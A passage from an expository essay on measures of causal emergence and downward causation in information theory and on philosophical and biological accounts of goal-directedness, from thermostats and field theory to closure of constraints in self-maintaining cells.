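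The second simulation used Craig Reynolds's flocking model with ten artificial birds. Each bird flies towards the centre of the flock, aligns its direction with its neighbours' and avoids the nearest bird. V was the flock's centre of mass. Ψ was positive only when the tendency to avoid other birds was moderate. When avoidance was strong, the birds scattered and the centre became hard to predict. With no avoidance, the birds circled a slowly moving centre. Its motion was easy to predict, but the predictive information from the individual birds added up to more than that from the centre itself, so Ψ was negative. Rosas and colleagues stress that a negative Ψ does not rule out emergence.

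The recordings came from 64 electrodes on the left side of a macaque's brain while the animal reached for things. Rosas and colleagues trained a decoder to estimate the position of the right wrist from the 64 signals, and used its estimate as V. They could not use the wrist's actual position because the electrodes missed some of the relevant brain activity, so the position did not supervene on the recordings. Without supervenience, even a signal unrelated to the brain could have a positive Ψ just by being predictable from its own past.

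Over 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275 ± 0.002 and Γ was 0.049 ± 0.002. Ψ remained positive over intervals of up to about 0.2 seconds. A wrist hardly moves in 8 milliseconds, and brain signals persist too, so the positive Ψ could have the same explanation as the parity of the unchanging switches. To check, Rosas and colleagues shuffled the wrist positions in time and retrained the decoder. Ψ was significantly lower, so persistence in the signals does not explain all of the original score.

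All these findings rest on Ψ and Γ. They are evidence of causal emergence and perhaps decoupling, but they do not show downward causation as Rosas and colleagues define it. The same is true of some later work on human brain scans, which Mediano and colleagues review. That work measured decoupling between pairs of brain regions because no efficient method existed for three or more. Synergy made up a larger share of the total information in human brains than in macaque brains, and it was highest in regions that combine several senses or support abstract thought.

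### Information that several parts share

Ψ can be negative even when synergy is present, because it subtracts shared information once for every part that carries it. Suppose that three switches always agree and never change, while two others change at random but always keep the same joint parity. Let V record both the shared value of the first three and the parity of the other two. V predicts its own future perfectly, which gives 2 bits of information. Each of the first three switches predicts the same one of those bits, so Ψ is 2 − 3 = −1. The other bit, the parity of the last two switches, is synergistic because it is not available from any single switch.

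*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) adds the surplus back in stages, starting with the information that all the parts share. In the flocking model, the first stage raises Ψ from −1.39 to 0.66 when the birds do not avoid each other, and from 0.63 to 0.78 when avoidance is moderate. With strong avoidance the motion is almost random, yet Ψ is about 0.34 with or without the correction. Ψ is then positive for all three flocks, so all three count as emergent. After the full correction, the rigid flock without avoidance has the highest score, whereas the flock with moderate avoidance ranked highest under the original criterion. Sas and colleagues want to explore the model in finer detail before drawing firm conclusions from this change.

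They also analysed films of ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in six groups of ten in a shallow tank. With the centre of the school as V, the first correction raised Ψ from −0.01 to 0.98. Δ rose only from −1.28 to −1.10. They take this to suggest no downward causation, but a negative Δ is as inconclusive as a negative Ψ.

The correction requires a redundancy rule, so the result no longer holds for every rule. Sas and colleagues use minimum mutual information, which is quick to calculate and behaves like several other rules in systems with bell-shaped distributions. In other systems, it can give strange results. For example, suppose two coins lie untouched on a table, and V is the pair of faces they show. V gives 2 bits of information about its own future and each coin contributes 1, so the uncorrected Ψ is zero. Because each coin carries 1 bit about the pair, minimum mutual information counts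 1 bit as shared, even though the two coins carry different bits. The correction adds that bit, so the coins appear to have 1 bit of causal emergence.

Parts cannot share more information than the least informative one has, so this rule makes the first correction as large as possible. Other rules could give the fish a value anywhere between −0.01 and 0.98.

### Subtracting the parts' separate effects

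Mingzhe Yang, Shuo Wang and Jiang Zhang of Beijing Normal University replace passive observation with intervention in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*. They set all the parts independently and uniformly at random, as in calculations of effective information (EI), and define the downward causation on part j as

DCⱼ = EI(x → xⱼ′) − Σᵢ EI(xᵢ → xⱼ′),

where xⱼ′ is the part's next value. This is the effect of the whole on one part, minus the effects that the parts have on it separately. Under the copying rule, DC is 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the first switch and zero for the other two.

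Their other example makes the first switch's next value (X1 AND X2) XOR X3. In words, the first switch copies X3 unless X1 and X2 are both 1, in which case it takes the opposite value. The calculation has three steps:

- The three switches together determine the result, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the whole has an effect of 1 bit.
- X1 alone has no effect, and neither does X2, because as long as X3 is random the result is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.
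- The result equals X3 three times in four. Someone who knows only X3 therefore has the same uncertainty as someone waiting to see whether the safe opens, 0.811 bits, and the effect of X3 is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits.

The downward causation is 1 − 0 − 0 − 0.189 = 0.811 bits.

Yang and colleagues divide this into two parts by treating the first switch as an individual and the other two as its environment. If X2 is 0, the environment determines the result. If X2 is 1, the result also depends on X1, and the environment alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. On average it leaves 0.5 bits, so its joint effect is 0.5 bits. Subtracting the individual's own effect and the environment's joint effect from the whole effect gives 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. They call this flexibility, the individual's ability to respond to its surroundings. The remaining 0.5 − 0.189 = 0.311 bits is synergy within the environment.

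This measure is never negative and needs no separate redundancy rule, because Yang and colleagues take the redundancy between independently set parts to be zero. That assumption is itself a choice. Under it, the safe has 0.189 bits of synergy, whereas using minimum mutual information as the redundancy rule gives 0.5 bits, even though the two people decide independently.

A part can influence the result even when its separate effect is zero. Under the copying rule, flipping any one switch while holding the others fixed always changes the result, so each switch is a cause by Woodward's standard. The measure gives each switch zero because it lets the others vary, and a flip then changes the result in either direction equally often. The formula contains no macro variable, and its "whole" is the complete micro state, so a positive score is no evidence against Kim.

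To calculate DC, investigators need the rule the system follows, or a model of it. Yang and colleagues apply their method to a machine-learning model that forecasts air quality, and say they aim to interpret such models, not to infer causes directly from observations. Their results therefore apply to the real atmosphere only as far as the model captures how the atmosphere works.

### Watching a system and setting its state

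Under the combined rule, observation and intervention give different values. When the system runs undisturbed, the first switch shows the previous parity, which matches the present parity nine times in ten, so the switch carries 0.53 bits about the present parity and therefore about its own next value. Δ falls from 1 to 0.47 bits, although the rule is the same. The interventional measure is still 1 bit because intervening sets the switches afresh.

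Observation can also suggest an influence that does not exist. Suppose a hidden device picks a random bit at each step, sets the first two switches to a random pair with that parity, and sends the bit to the third switch one step later. The parity of the first two switches then predicts the third perfectly, while no single switch predicts it at all, so Δ is 1 bit. But flipping either of the first two switches has no effect on the third. In the macaque, activity that the electrodes missed could have the same effect as the hidden device.

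Rosas and colleagues object to uniform interventions because these may include transitions that the system never makes. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to describe a system's usual behaviour. For a system that regulates itself, however, the unusual transitions can be the important ones, because the better the regulation works, the less of it an observer can see. Under the earlier rule that restores even parity by flipping the first switch, a system left alone is always even after the first step, so its parity carries no information and Δ is −1. Setting the switches at random makes the parity odd half the time, and the interventional measure then gives 1 bit of downward causation on the first switch.

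### Other ways to divide the system

Mediano and colleagues accept that the synergy in the copying system disappears when the system is redescribed with its parity as one of the parts. Redescription can also create downward causation. Suppose a system has two switches, and at each step the second takes the first's present value while a coin toss resets the first. The first switch alone determines the second's next value, so the interventional score is zero. The same system can also be described by the value of the second switch and whether the two switches match. If they match, the second switch keeps its value, and if they differ, it changes. Neither fact alone predicts the second switch's next value, but together they determine it, so the score rises to 1 bit.

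An engineer can remove or replace one switch at a time, which is a good reason to prefer the first description for switches. The right division is much less clear in a brain. Rosas and colleagues point out that each scalp electrode picks up a mixture of sources, and they do not know how such mixing affects a system's emergence capacity. They suggest that a system with synergy under every reasonable division might have a stronger kind of emergence, but they do not say which divisions are reasonable.

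### A single XOR gate

Pocket calculators use XOR gates to add binary numbers. If coin tosses set the two inputs of an XOR gate, the inputs have a joint effect of 1 bit on the output and no separate effects. That is 1 bit of downward causation, the most that a part with two states can have. But the gate has no goal, because changing one input changes the output and nothing restores the earlier value.

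The rule that restores even parity uses the same operation, since it sets the first switch to the XOR of the other two. It also scores 1 bit, as does the copying rule, which regulates nothing. Dividing the score into flexibility and environmental synergy separates these two rules, but not in the way the names suggest. The copying rule's whole bit is flexibility, while the regulating rule has zero flexibility because the other two switches alone determine the first switch's new value.

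## What it takes for a system to have a goal

Goal pursuit needs its own definition because a measure of how a whole affects its parts cannot identify it. Four cases show how the main proposals differ: a marble settling in a bowl, a river reaching the sea, a thermostat heating a room, and a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient.

A swimming *E. coli* bacterium alternates between straight runs and tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It compares the current sugar concentration with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Its runs up the gradient therefore last longer than its runs down, and on average it moves towards the sugar.

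### Negative feedback

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that negative feedback governs goal-directed behaviour. A system with negative feedback detects how far it is from a target and acts to reduce the difference. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, gives the example of a homing torpedo. A sensor detects when the torpedo strays from its course towards a ship, a controller corrects the course, and the sensor registers the effect of the correction.

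The thermostat and the bacterium both work this way. The marble does too if any restoring effect counts as feedback, since gravity pulls it back towards the bottom when it rolls up the side of the bowl. A definition that excludes the marble has to require a signal that is separate from the quantity it helps to correct.

A simple equation describes the thermostat:

dT/dt = −k(T − Tout) + g(T* − T)

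T is the temperature of the room, Tout the temperature outside and T* the set point. The constant k gives the rate at which heat leaks out, and g gives the strength of the heater's response to each degree of error. This thermostat adjusts the heat in proportion to the error instead of switching it on and off, and for simplicity it can also cool the room. The temperature settles where the two terms cancel:

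T = (kTout + gT*)/(k + g)

Let k be 0.1 per hour, g 0.9 per hour and T* 20°C. When it is 5°C outside, the room settles at (0.5 + 18)/1 = 18.5°C, and when it is −5°C outside, it settles at 17.5°C. A ten-degree change outdoors moves the room by one degree, whereas an unheated room would eventually change by the full ten. If an open window cools the room to 13.5°C on the milder day, the 5-degree gap from 18.5°C shrinks to 1.8 degrees one hour after the window is shut and to 0.25 after three. The room never reaches 20°C because this controller supplies heat only while there is an error. Raising g to 9.9 per hour brings the room to 19.85°C on the milder day.

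The equation explains how the thermostat pursues its goal, but it does not determine the value of T*. If somebody sets the dial to 17°C, the room settles at 15.8°C on the milder day and recovers from disturbances at the same rate as before.

The equation can hold even without a controller. A very large tank of water at 20°C would exchange heat with the room in proportion to their difference in temperature, so the room could obey the same equation. We can distinguish the two cases by intervening on the sensor, which only the thermostat has. If someone warms the sensor to 20°C by hand, the heating stops and the rest of the room cools.

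### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and the philosopher Ernest Nagel in 1979 instead began from how goal-directed things behave. They looked for persistence, returning to a course towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity, finding such a course from many different starting points. The bacterium has both. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, point out that the water's resistance and the bacterium's imperfect steering keep pushing it off course, yet it recovers as long as it stays in the gradient. It can also enter the gradient at any point. A thrown ball lacks persistence because it does not return to its path after a gust of wind.

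The river passes both tests within limits. If a tree falls across it, the water rises and flows around or over the tree, and rain that falls anywhere in the river's basin can join it. But water cannot climb a ridge to reach a lower place on the other side, so the Jordan ends in the Dead Sea rather than the ocean.

Nagel saw that a ball released at the lip of a bowl also passes this test, but he was unwilling to call it goal-directed. He therefore required an independent mechanism too complex for its action to be explained simply by natural laws, such as the governor that keeps an engine's speed steady. McShea objects that a governor obeys natural laws just as a ball does, and that there is no principled way to separate lawlike processes from others.

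The objection is fair to Nagel's wording, but one can keep his distinction by asking whether the link between a deviation and its correction can be broken while the rest of the system stays intact. Cutting a wire breaks that link in the thermostat. Removing the bacterium's receptor for a particular sugar leaves a cell that still swims but no longer follows that sugar. In the bowl, the slope under the marble directly produces the force on it, so there is no link to break. The river and the water tank have no such link either.

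This test identifies a mechanism by which a system pursues an outcome, and persistence and plasticity help an observer work out what that outcome is. They don't explain why the system pursues it. If the connection between the bacterium's receptor and its tumbling were reversed, the cell would move away from sugar just as persistently.

### Goals as attractors

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen replaces these lists of symptoms with a single idea from dynamical systems theory, defining a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. A system compensates for a disturbance as long as the disturbance leaves it in the attractor's basin, the set of states that lead to the attractor. On his account, this explains persistence, plasticity and negative feedback together.

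The phrase "far from equilibrium" excludes the marble, which needs no further energy to stay where it is once friction has brought it to rest. It resembles the freely swinging pendulum in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors*, which stops at its lowest position wherever it started. The heated room, by contrast, stays at 18.5°C only because the heater replaces the 1.35 degrees' worth of heat that the room loses every hour. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from CLEA, a research centre at Heylighen's university, accordingly counts the thermostat among systems that achieve goals.

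Whether the river qualifies depends on what one takes the system to be. A litre of water runs down to the lowest place it can reach, much like the marble. But the river as a whole keeps flowing only because the sun evaporates water that later falls on the hills, and its flow can settle again after a disturbance. The flow is therefore plausibly a far-from-equilibrium attractor, and by the same reasoning so is a laser's wave. McShea reports that Heylighen also requires some autonomy or agency, which may exclude the river and the laser, but then the definition depends largely on what those terms mean.

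The thermostat's attractor is 18.5°C on the milder day and 17.5°C on the colder one, while its set point is 20°C on both. If its goal is the attractor, the goal changes with the weather, but if its goal is the set point, the thermostat doesn't reach it on either day. Principia Cybernetica Web allows a goal to be a range of acceptable states, such as a body temperature between about 35 and 40°C, which avoids this problem. But then something has to determine which states are acceptable. The site gives survival as the criterion for body temperature. For a room, the criterion is the comfort of the people in it.

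Attractors let one derive the outcome from the equations, but those equations already contain the set point T*, so the derivation does not explain it. Heylighen further argues that suitable attractors can arise by themselves in networks of chemical reactions. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also tie goals to self-maintenance, treating them as temporary attractors that serve the organism's organisation as a whole.

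### Guidance by a larger field

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, thinks that the surroundings of a goal-directed thing get too little attention in accounts of this kind. In his field theory, a goal-directed thing is a small entity inside a larger physical structure, the field, which directs it. A sea turtle, for example, uses the earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where it was born. Because the field is present wherever the turtle goes, the turtle can correct its path if a current carries it off course, and it can start its journey from almost anywhere. On this view, a goal-directed thing is guided by something large that is already present, even though it appears to be guided by a future state.

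A field in this sense must influence things over a whole region and stay stable long enough to guide them. It need not be a field in the physicist's sense. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) counts chemical gradients, advertising, mosquitoes and the solid bank of a lake, which directs rain back into the water, as fields. At their summer peak, the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic weigh about 96 million pounds in total and can take 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou. Caribou herds move to where the mosquitoes are less dense, as cells in an embryo follow a chemical gradient.

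Experiments on dung beetles support part of the theory. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung rolls it away from the pile in a straight line, so that other beetles do not steal it. Beetles fitted with shields that hid the night sky became disoriented, while those that could see the Milky Way kept to a straight path. A study of only the beetle's nerves and muscles would miss its reliance on the sky to stay on course.

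McShea says he is making an empirical claim about all known goal-directed systems, not offering a definition. A car could in principle reach its destination without outside guidance by carrying out a stored list of every turn and touch of the brakes. But the slightest error would make it fail, so he thinks such systems are not practical.

The theory therefore requires a larger structure to influence something inside it. McShea calls this influence upper direction. Duke University's *Teleology* illustrates it with a helium balloon that someone moves 3 centimetres to the left. On average, the atoms inside also move 3 centimetres left, although a particular atom may drift right at first. McShea avoids the term "downward causation" because he does not want his theory to depend on the dispute over reduction. He rejects reductionism, but says reductionists may treat upper direction as a shorthand.

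The theory can stay neutral here because upper direction is usually not the kind of causation that Kim attacked. Babcock and McShea say that a field contains the things it guides, but that those things are not parts of its mechanism. Turtles are not parts of the earth's magnetic field, so its effect on them is ordinary causation between separate things, like the wire's effect on the bead. Embryos come closer to the contested case because their cells secrete the chemicals whose gradients guide them. Even there, the gradient consists of molecules and acts on cells, as the light in a laser acts on atoms. Field theory therefore makes goal-directedness depend on larger structures, but it does not show that a whole acts on its own parts.

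Goal-directedness also requires that the entities within a field can wander. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, argues that persistent and plastic behaviour appears when local influences and direction from above are in balance. An entity must stray sometimes, so that there are errors to correct, and respond to the field enough to correct them.

### What the field leaves out

The accounts classify the four cases as follows:

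| Account | Marble | River | Thermostat | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback with a separate signal | no | no | yes | yes |
| Persistence and plasticity alone | yes | yes, within its basin | yes | yes |
| Nagel's version | no | no | yes | yes |
| Heylighen's attractors | no | depends on the choice of system | yes | yes |
| Field theory | minimally | minimally | yes, but the field is unclear | yes |

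Critics of field theory object mainly to its treatment of the marble and the river. García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, argues that it describes too many physical processes as goal-directed. He distinguishes "terminal" processes, which simply run towards greater entropy, from "targeted" ones, which use that tendency to stay away from equilibrium. The marble's loss of energy to friction and the river's flow downhill are both terminal. A bacterium uses terminal processes to maintain itself, and generates some of its own guidance. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, try to show how linked terminal processes could produce such a system.

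McShea and Babcock accept that the marble is goal-directed to a small degree. They grade systems by complexity, counting how many levels of fields and guided entities are nested and how many such arrangements run in parallel. The marble has one level, while a beetle has many because separate systems steer it around obstacles, respond to smells and control its growth. They think the scale should be continuous, because otherwise goal-directedness would have to appear suddenly at the origin of life. Continuity is a reasonable hope for a research programme, but the scale measures how complex the guidance is, which does not settle whether a system at the lowest point already pursues a goal. Nagel's distinction does not follow the scale either, since even a very simple thermostat has a link between error and correction that one can cut.

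Nahas and Sachs (2023), in *What's at stake in the debate over naturalizing teleology?*, object that field theory makes a heat-seeking missile and a bacterium goal-directed in the same way. They add that McShea and Babcock never define the standards by which they judge their explanation a success. The missile and the bacterium may well pursue their targets in the same way, but engineers gave the missile its target, while nobody gave the bacterium its attraction to sugar. This difference is a problem for field theory only if the theory is meant to explain where goals come from.

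McShea writes that the field is the only possible source of information about the goal, which is in tension with his claim that a field's effect depends on the entity. A neon sign beside a restaurant draws hungry drivers to the restaurant and moths to the sign, while a coyote keeps away. Likewise, one species of bacterium climbs a sugar gradient that another species, with different receptors, ignores. The gradient contains information about where the sugar is, but the cell's own machinery determines whether it climbs, descends or swims at random, so the preference for the goal comes from the entity.

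The gap is easier to see in a thermostat. McShea includes human-made devices in his theory, and the obvious candidate for the thermostat's field is the air around its sensor. The sensor detects that the air is at 18.5°C, but the target of 20°C is set on the dial. The air is also not a stable guide independent of the device, because the heater constantly changes its temperature. Calling the household a social field that directs the thermostat through the person who turns the dial would let the theory fit every case, which would make it hard to test. The John Templeton Foundation, which funds work on the theory, has published a project description acknowledging that more work is needed on what counts as a field and how fields direct things.

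According to Duke University's page, natural selection explains where goal-directed mechanisms come from, while fields explain how they work from moment to moment. On this view, field theory takes the bacterium's preference for sugar as given.

### Swapping parts that do the same job

Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger also start from feedback, but they add a test that biologists could carry out. They divide a feedback system into a performer, which carries out an operation, and a controller, which checks the result. A comparator in the controller measures the difference between the actual state and the goal, and sends an error signal until the difference is small enough. All operations that make the difference small enough form an equivalence class. In the heated room, a gas boiler, an electric heater and a heat pump belong to the same class if they supply the same heat for the same error.

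A biologist can test for such a class by replacing an operation that performs some function in one organism with a different operation from another organism. If the function survives, Auletta and colleagues conclude that the host responds to the outcome regardless of how it is produced. They insist that the swap take place inside a single organism. If two species do the same job in different ways, one can explain each separately from the bottom up, and the equivalence may exist only in the biologist's classification.

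The bacterial enzyme RNase P passes this test, since each of its two versions works in the other's host. Auletta and colleagues admit the result is not decisive. Both versions descend from a common ancestor and share the core that catalyzes the reaction, so shared chemistry could explain why they are interchangeable. They propose a harder experiment, in which an RNA molecule, perhaps one made in the laboratory, replaces an unrelated protein that does the same job. They say success would demonstrate top-down causation "without ambiguity", but failure would not necessarily refute it.

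Even the harder experiment would not show that anything is monitoring the outcome, because systems without goals pass similar tests. A steel ball comes to rest in the same place as the glass marble it replaces, and an XOR gate made of relays gives the same outputs as one made of transistors. Successful replacement shows that some differences between parts do not matter.

A more revealing test is to swap in a part that does the job badly and see whether the rest of the system compensates. Suppose two rooms are at 18.5°C when it is 5°C outside. The thermostat controls the heater in one room, and the heater in the other has a fixed output. If each heater is replaced with one that gives half as much heat for the same signal, the room with the fixed heater drops to 11.75°C. In the other room, the thermostat's error signal grows, which makes up for most of the lost heat, and the temperature drops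 only to 17.3°C. A similar response in a cell would be good evidence of control, although some of the compensation might come from ordinary chemistry, as when an unused ingredient accumulates and speeds up a reaction.

Auletta and colleagues hold that a top-down cause, such as a goal, works only in combination with ordinary lower-level causes and adds no energy, so it breaks no conservation law. They regard the goal and the form of the feedback loop as things that no lower-level explanation can replace.

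They reject the thermostat, however, as an independent example of information control, because people built it and set its goal. In simple organisms, they say, genes determine the goals, which stay the same throughout life and across a species. The genome then sets the goal as a person does for a thermostat, and its contents must be explained by its own history. They do offer one clue to why a goal matters. Processes on which the whole organism depends require a state such as a steady internal temperature, even though the controller itself does not need it.

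### Selecting the goal

George Ellis extended this scheme to cases in which goals change. In essays of around 2012, he distinguished five kinds of top-down causation, with small variations in the list from one essay to another:

| Kind | What the higher level supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | a structure and starting data that lead to a set result | a sorting program |
| Non-adaptive information control | a fixed goal for feedback | a thermostat |
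| Adaptive selection | a criterion for keeping some variants and discarding others | natural selection |
| Adaptive information control | goals for feedback that can themselves change by selection | an animal that learns to seek a new food |
| Intelligent | criteria that people choose by thinking about them | an engineer deciding what a building needs |

Adaptive information control is the level at which a system selects its goals instead of merely pursuing them. The heated room can illustrate it. Suppose that the occupant turns the dial up while the room is colder than some comfortable temperature C, and down while it is warmer:

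dT*/dt = r(C − T)

The constant r sets how quickly the occupant turns the dial. If C is 19°C, the dial ends at 20.6°C when it is 5°C outside and at 21.7°C when it is −5°C outside. The room settles at 19°C in both cases, so the weather no longer affects its resting temperature. The equations now explain the value of T*, but C is an unexplained input to the model, as T* was before. A further equation could derive C from the occupant's health or heating bills, but it would contain a criterion of its own.

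Ellis (2023), in *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology*, approaches the problem through Aristotle's four kinds of cause. The material cause of a silver bowl is the silver, the formal cause its shape, the efficient cause the smith and his craft, and the final cause the purpose he made it for. Ellis reinterprets efficient causes as the reliable laws that operate at each level of a system. He argues that formal, material and final causes can all work downwards, but explicitly leaves aside whether one could predict the higher-level behaviour from the lower levels alone.

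Under this classification, the thermostat's metal and wires are its material cause, and their arrangement into a loop is its formal cause. The cooling of the sensor, which turns up the heat, is an efficient cause. Only the final cause, the comfort of the people who live there, explains why the set point is 20°C. Ellis connects final causes in human life with values, which he places at the level of the individual person. This correctly traces the thermostat's goal to a person's values, but it doesn't explain where those values come from.

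A bacterium has no designer and, as far as anyone knows, no values. Ellis says that random molecular motion plays an important part in making agency possible, and a molecule inside a cell collides with water molecules about 10¹³ times a second. Random motion can supply many alternatives, but something else has to determine which of them count as better. For that, Ellis can use an organisational account of biological function, in which a part's function is what it does to keep the whole organism working from day to day, whatever its evolutionary history. Climbing a sugar gradient would then be a goal of the bacterium because the cell uses sugar to keep working. The preference for sugar would no longer be a bare assumption, provided that one can say exactly what it means for a cell to maintain itself, and why that differs from the persistence of a whirlpool or a laser.

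## Self-maintenance as a source of goals

A bacterium lasts only as long as it keeps replacing the proteins that break down and the material its membrane loses. Taking a computer apart, by contrast, does not make its chips decay. In 1790 Immanuel Kant treated the dependence of a thing's parts on the whole as the mark of life. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, base an account of goals on this dependence. They argue that a living system has its own continued existence as its goal because its activity helps produce the conditions it needs to exist, whereas a knife is for cutting because people make and use it for that.

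To explain a bacterium's preference for sugar in this way, the account has to say what a cell does that a whirlpool doesn't.

### Constraints that produce one another

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, give the most exact answer. They define a constraint relative to a process and a timescale. C is a constraint on the process A → B at timescale τ if it meets two conditions:

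- On that timescale, the process turns out differently with C than without it.
- The features of C that make the difference are the same after the process as before.

An enzyme meets both conditions for being a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It binds briefly to the reacting molecules but has returned to its original form when the reaction ends. Over days it breaks down, so it is not a constraint on that longer timescale. Similarly, blood vessels direct the flow of oxygen without changing shape during one circuit of the blood, although they grow and change over months. Like the wire that guides a bead, a constraint in this sense adds no energy or matter to the process. Often the process could in principle happen without it, but a reaction might then take centuries.

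One constraint depends on another if the second acts on a process that produces or repairs the first. For example, an enzyme depends on the cell's ribosomes, which assemble it and remain intact afterwards. A set of constraints has closure if every member depends directly on another member and also helps to produce another member. Dependence is direct if no further process is needed to complete the repair. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not split into two closed sets, since it would then be two systems.

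A very simple imaginary cell has an enzyme, a membrane and a supply of food. The enzyme turns food into new pieces of membrane and attaches them. The membrane holds ingredients from the food close enough together to form new enzyme. As a diagram, with the constraint on each process in brackets:

food → (enzyme) → membrane

food → (membrane) → enzyme

The metabolism of this cell consists of the two processes, and its closure consists of the two constraints, each of which helps produce the other. The dish that holds the cell is also a constraint, but it is outside the closed set because the cell does not produce it. If the enzyme also made a pigment that affected nothing else in the cell, the pigment would be outside too.

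Suppose that attaching a piece of membrane takes a second and forming an enzyme takes a minute. The membrane must then stay much the same for the minute the enzyme takes to form, which is possible only if new pieces keep replacing lost ones at a steady rate. Montévil and Mossio show that every closed set includes a case like this, in which a faster process maintains a slower constraint. Closure is therefore a relation that extends over time, so it cannot be observed in a snapshot of the cell.

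*The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) presents closure as a case of downward causation that makes teleology possible. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, argue that parts in a certain configuration have irreducible causal powers. Kim would accept that configured parts do things that scattered parts cannot, as the atoms of a table do. In the imaginary cell, the whole maintains the enzyme only in the sense that the membrane does, and the earlier enzyme maintained the membrane. This is a causal chain, which is compatible with the exclusion argument. The account of goals needs only this chain, so it can do without any stronger kind of downward causation.

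*A Matter of Time* (2026) recommends testing a claim of closure by interrupting a suspected constraint and observing whether the system restores it, replaces it or finds a way around it. The claim is weaker if the system does just as well without the constraint, cannot regenerate it, or gets it from the experimenter or a host. A thermostat fails the test because it does not replace its sensor when someone removes it. Since cells depend on their surroundings to different degrees, *A Matter of Time* recommends reporting the evidence on each point instead of a yes or no.

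### Work that rebuilds its own constraints

Maintaining constraints takes energy, and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman explains how a system can direct energy to that task. Hot gas released into the open air spreads out and does no useful work. The same gas in a cylinder pushes a piston, because the walls let it expand in only one direction. Kauffman therefore describes work as the constrained release of energy, a phrase he takes from the chemist Peter Atkins. But building the cylinder also took work.

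An engine's constraints come from outside. In Kauffman's work–constraint cycle, the system uses some of the work to build the constraints that made the work possible. The imaginary cell does this if it makes its enzyme and membrane with energy from breaking down food. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) describes this kind of closure as the step from a flame to a cell. Montévil and Mossio combine Kauffman's cycle with the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's idea that an organism produces all its own efficient causes, and they interpret those causes as constraints.

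Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed an imaginary molecular system, the autogen, to show how such an arrangement might begin. It links two processes that would each stop on its own. In one, two catalysts help produce each other until they use up the nearby ingredients or drift apart. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a closed shell, as the protein coats of some viruses do, until no loose molecules remain. Deacon supposes that the catalysts' reactions also produce the molecules that form the shell. The shell then tends to form where the catalysts are most active and traps some of them inside.

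Once the shell closes, the reactions run out of ingredients and stop. If the shell breaks where more ingredients are available, the catalysts start working again and produce material for a new shell, so the damage itself starts the repair. An intact autogen also needs no energy, so it can survive a shortage that would put out a flame.

The autogen makes it easier to imagine self-repair without a designer or a long history of selection. But it repairs itself only if the catalysts stay close together and the right ingredients are present, and nothing in it detects whether the repair has succeeded. It would not have a goal by the last section's test, which requires a separate signal. Deacon argues that it does have one because the same pair of processes keeps restoring the conditions for both, even though the molecules can all change.

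### Chemical organisation theory

Heylighen's group also looks for the first goals in self-maintaining chemistry, but uses a more general formalism, chemical organisation theory. CLEA defines an organisation as a network of reactions that is closed and self-producing. It is closed if the reactions produce only substances already in the network, and self-producing if they produce enough of each substance to replace what they use up. This sense of "closed" differs from Montévil and Mossio's closure.

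The imaginary cell becomes a reaction network if F stands for food, E for enzyme and M for membrane:

- F arrives from outside at 10 units an hour.
- F + E → M + E
- F + M → E + M
- E and M each break down and wash away.

The set of F, E and M is closed, because no reaction produces anything else. It is also self-producing, because if half the food becomes membrane and half becomes enzyme, the cell can replace hourly losses of 5 units of each. The set of F and E is not closed, because together they produce M. Food alone is an organisation too, since without enzyme or membrane it accumulates.

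The network's behavior after a disturbance depends on how fast the reactions run, which these definitions do not specify. Suppose each reaction runs at a rate equal to the product of the amounts that enter it, and E and M each break down at a rate equal to their amount. The cell then settles at 5 units of enzyme, 5 of membrane and 1 of food. If someone removes all the enzyme, the membrane produces more and the cell returns to the same state, but if someone removes both the enzyme and the membrane, neither comes back.

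Halving the food supply halves the enzyme and the membrane to 2.5 units each, just as a weaker pump dims a laser. Only the amount of food inside the cell returns to its earlier value of 1. If the goal is the quantity that the cell holds steady, then it is the food level. On the self-maintenance account, the goal is instead for the enzyme and membrane to continue to exist, in whatever amounts.

*A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) represents the closure of constraints as a fixed point, A(φ) = φ, meaning that the system's operation A reproduces its state φ. In this theory the state determines where the system's boundary lies, so reproducing the state also reproduces the boundary. The imaginary cell satisfies the equation at 5, 5 and 1. A laser at steady brightness satisfies an equation of the same form, but its light does not produce the mirrors that confine it. A fixed point therefore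 amounts to closure only if reproducing the state also reproduces the constraints.

According to CLEA, simulations show that organisations appear spontaneously in reaction networks that are large and complex enough, although the group does not yet know how large. It also reports that, in the long run, the attractors of such networks correspond to organisations. To test how resilient organisations are, the researchers add or remove substances and reactions and record whether each organisation survives, collapses or changes into another. They found that a group of organisations that turn into one another can be more resilient than any one of them.

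CLEA proposes that negative feedback makes an organisation resilient, whereas sets of molecules that only speed up one another's production tend to use up their food and collapse. The imaginary cell settles down because food flows in steadily and the cell's growth slows as food becomes scarce. If it had only a fixed stock of food, the same reactions would use it up and the cell would disappear.

### Whether a flame has a goal

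A candle flame also helps keep itself going. It keeps the temperature high enough for burning, turns wax into vapour, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and removes waste. If self-maintenance of this kind is enough for having a goal, then candle flames and hurricanes have goals, and the theory does not explain what is special about life.

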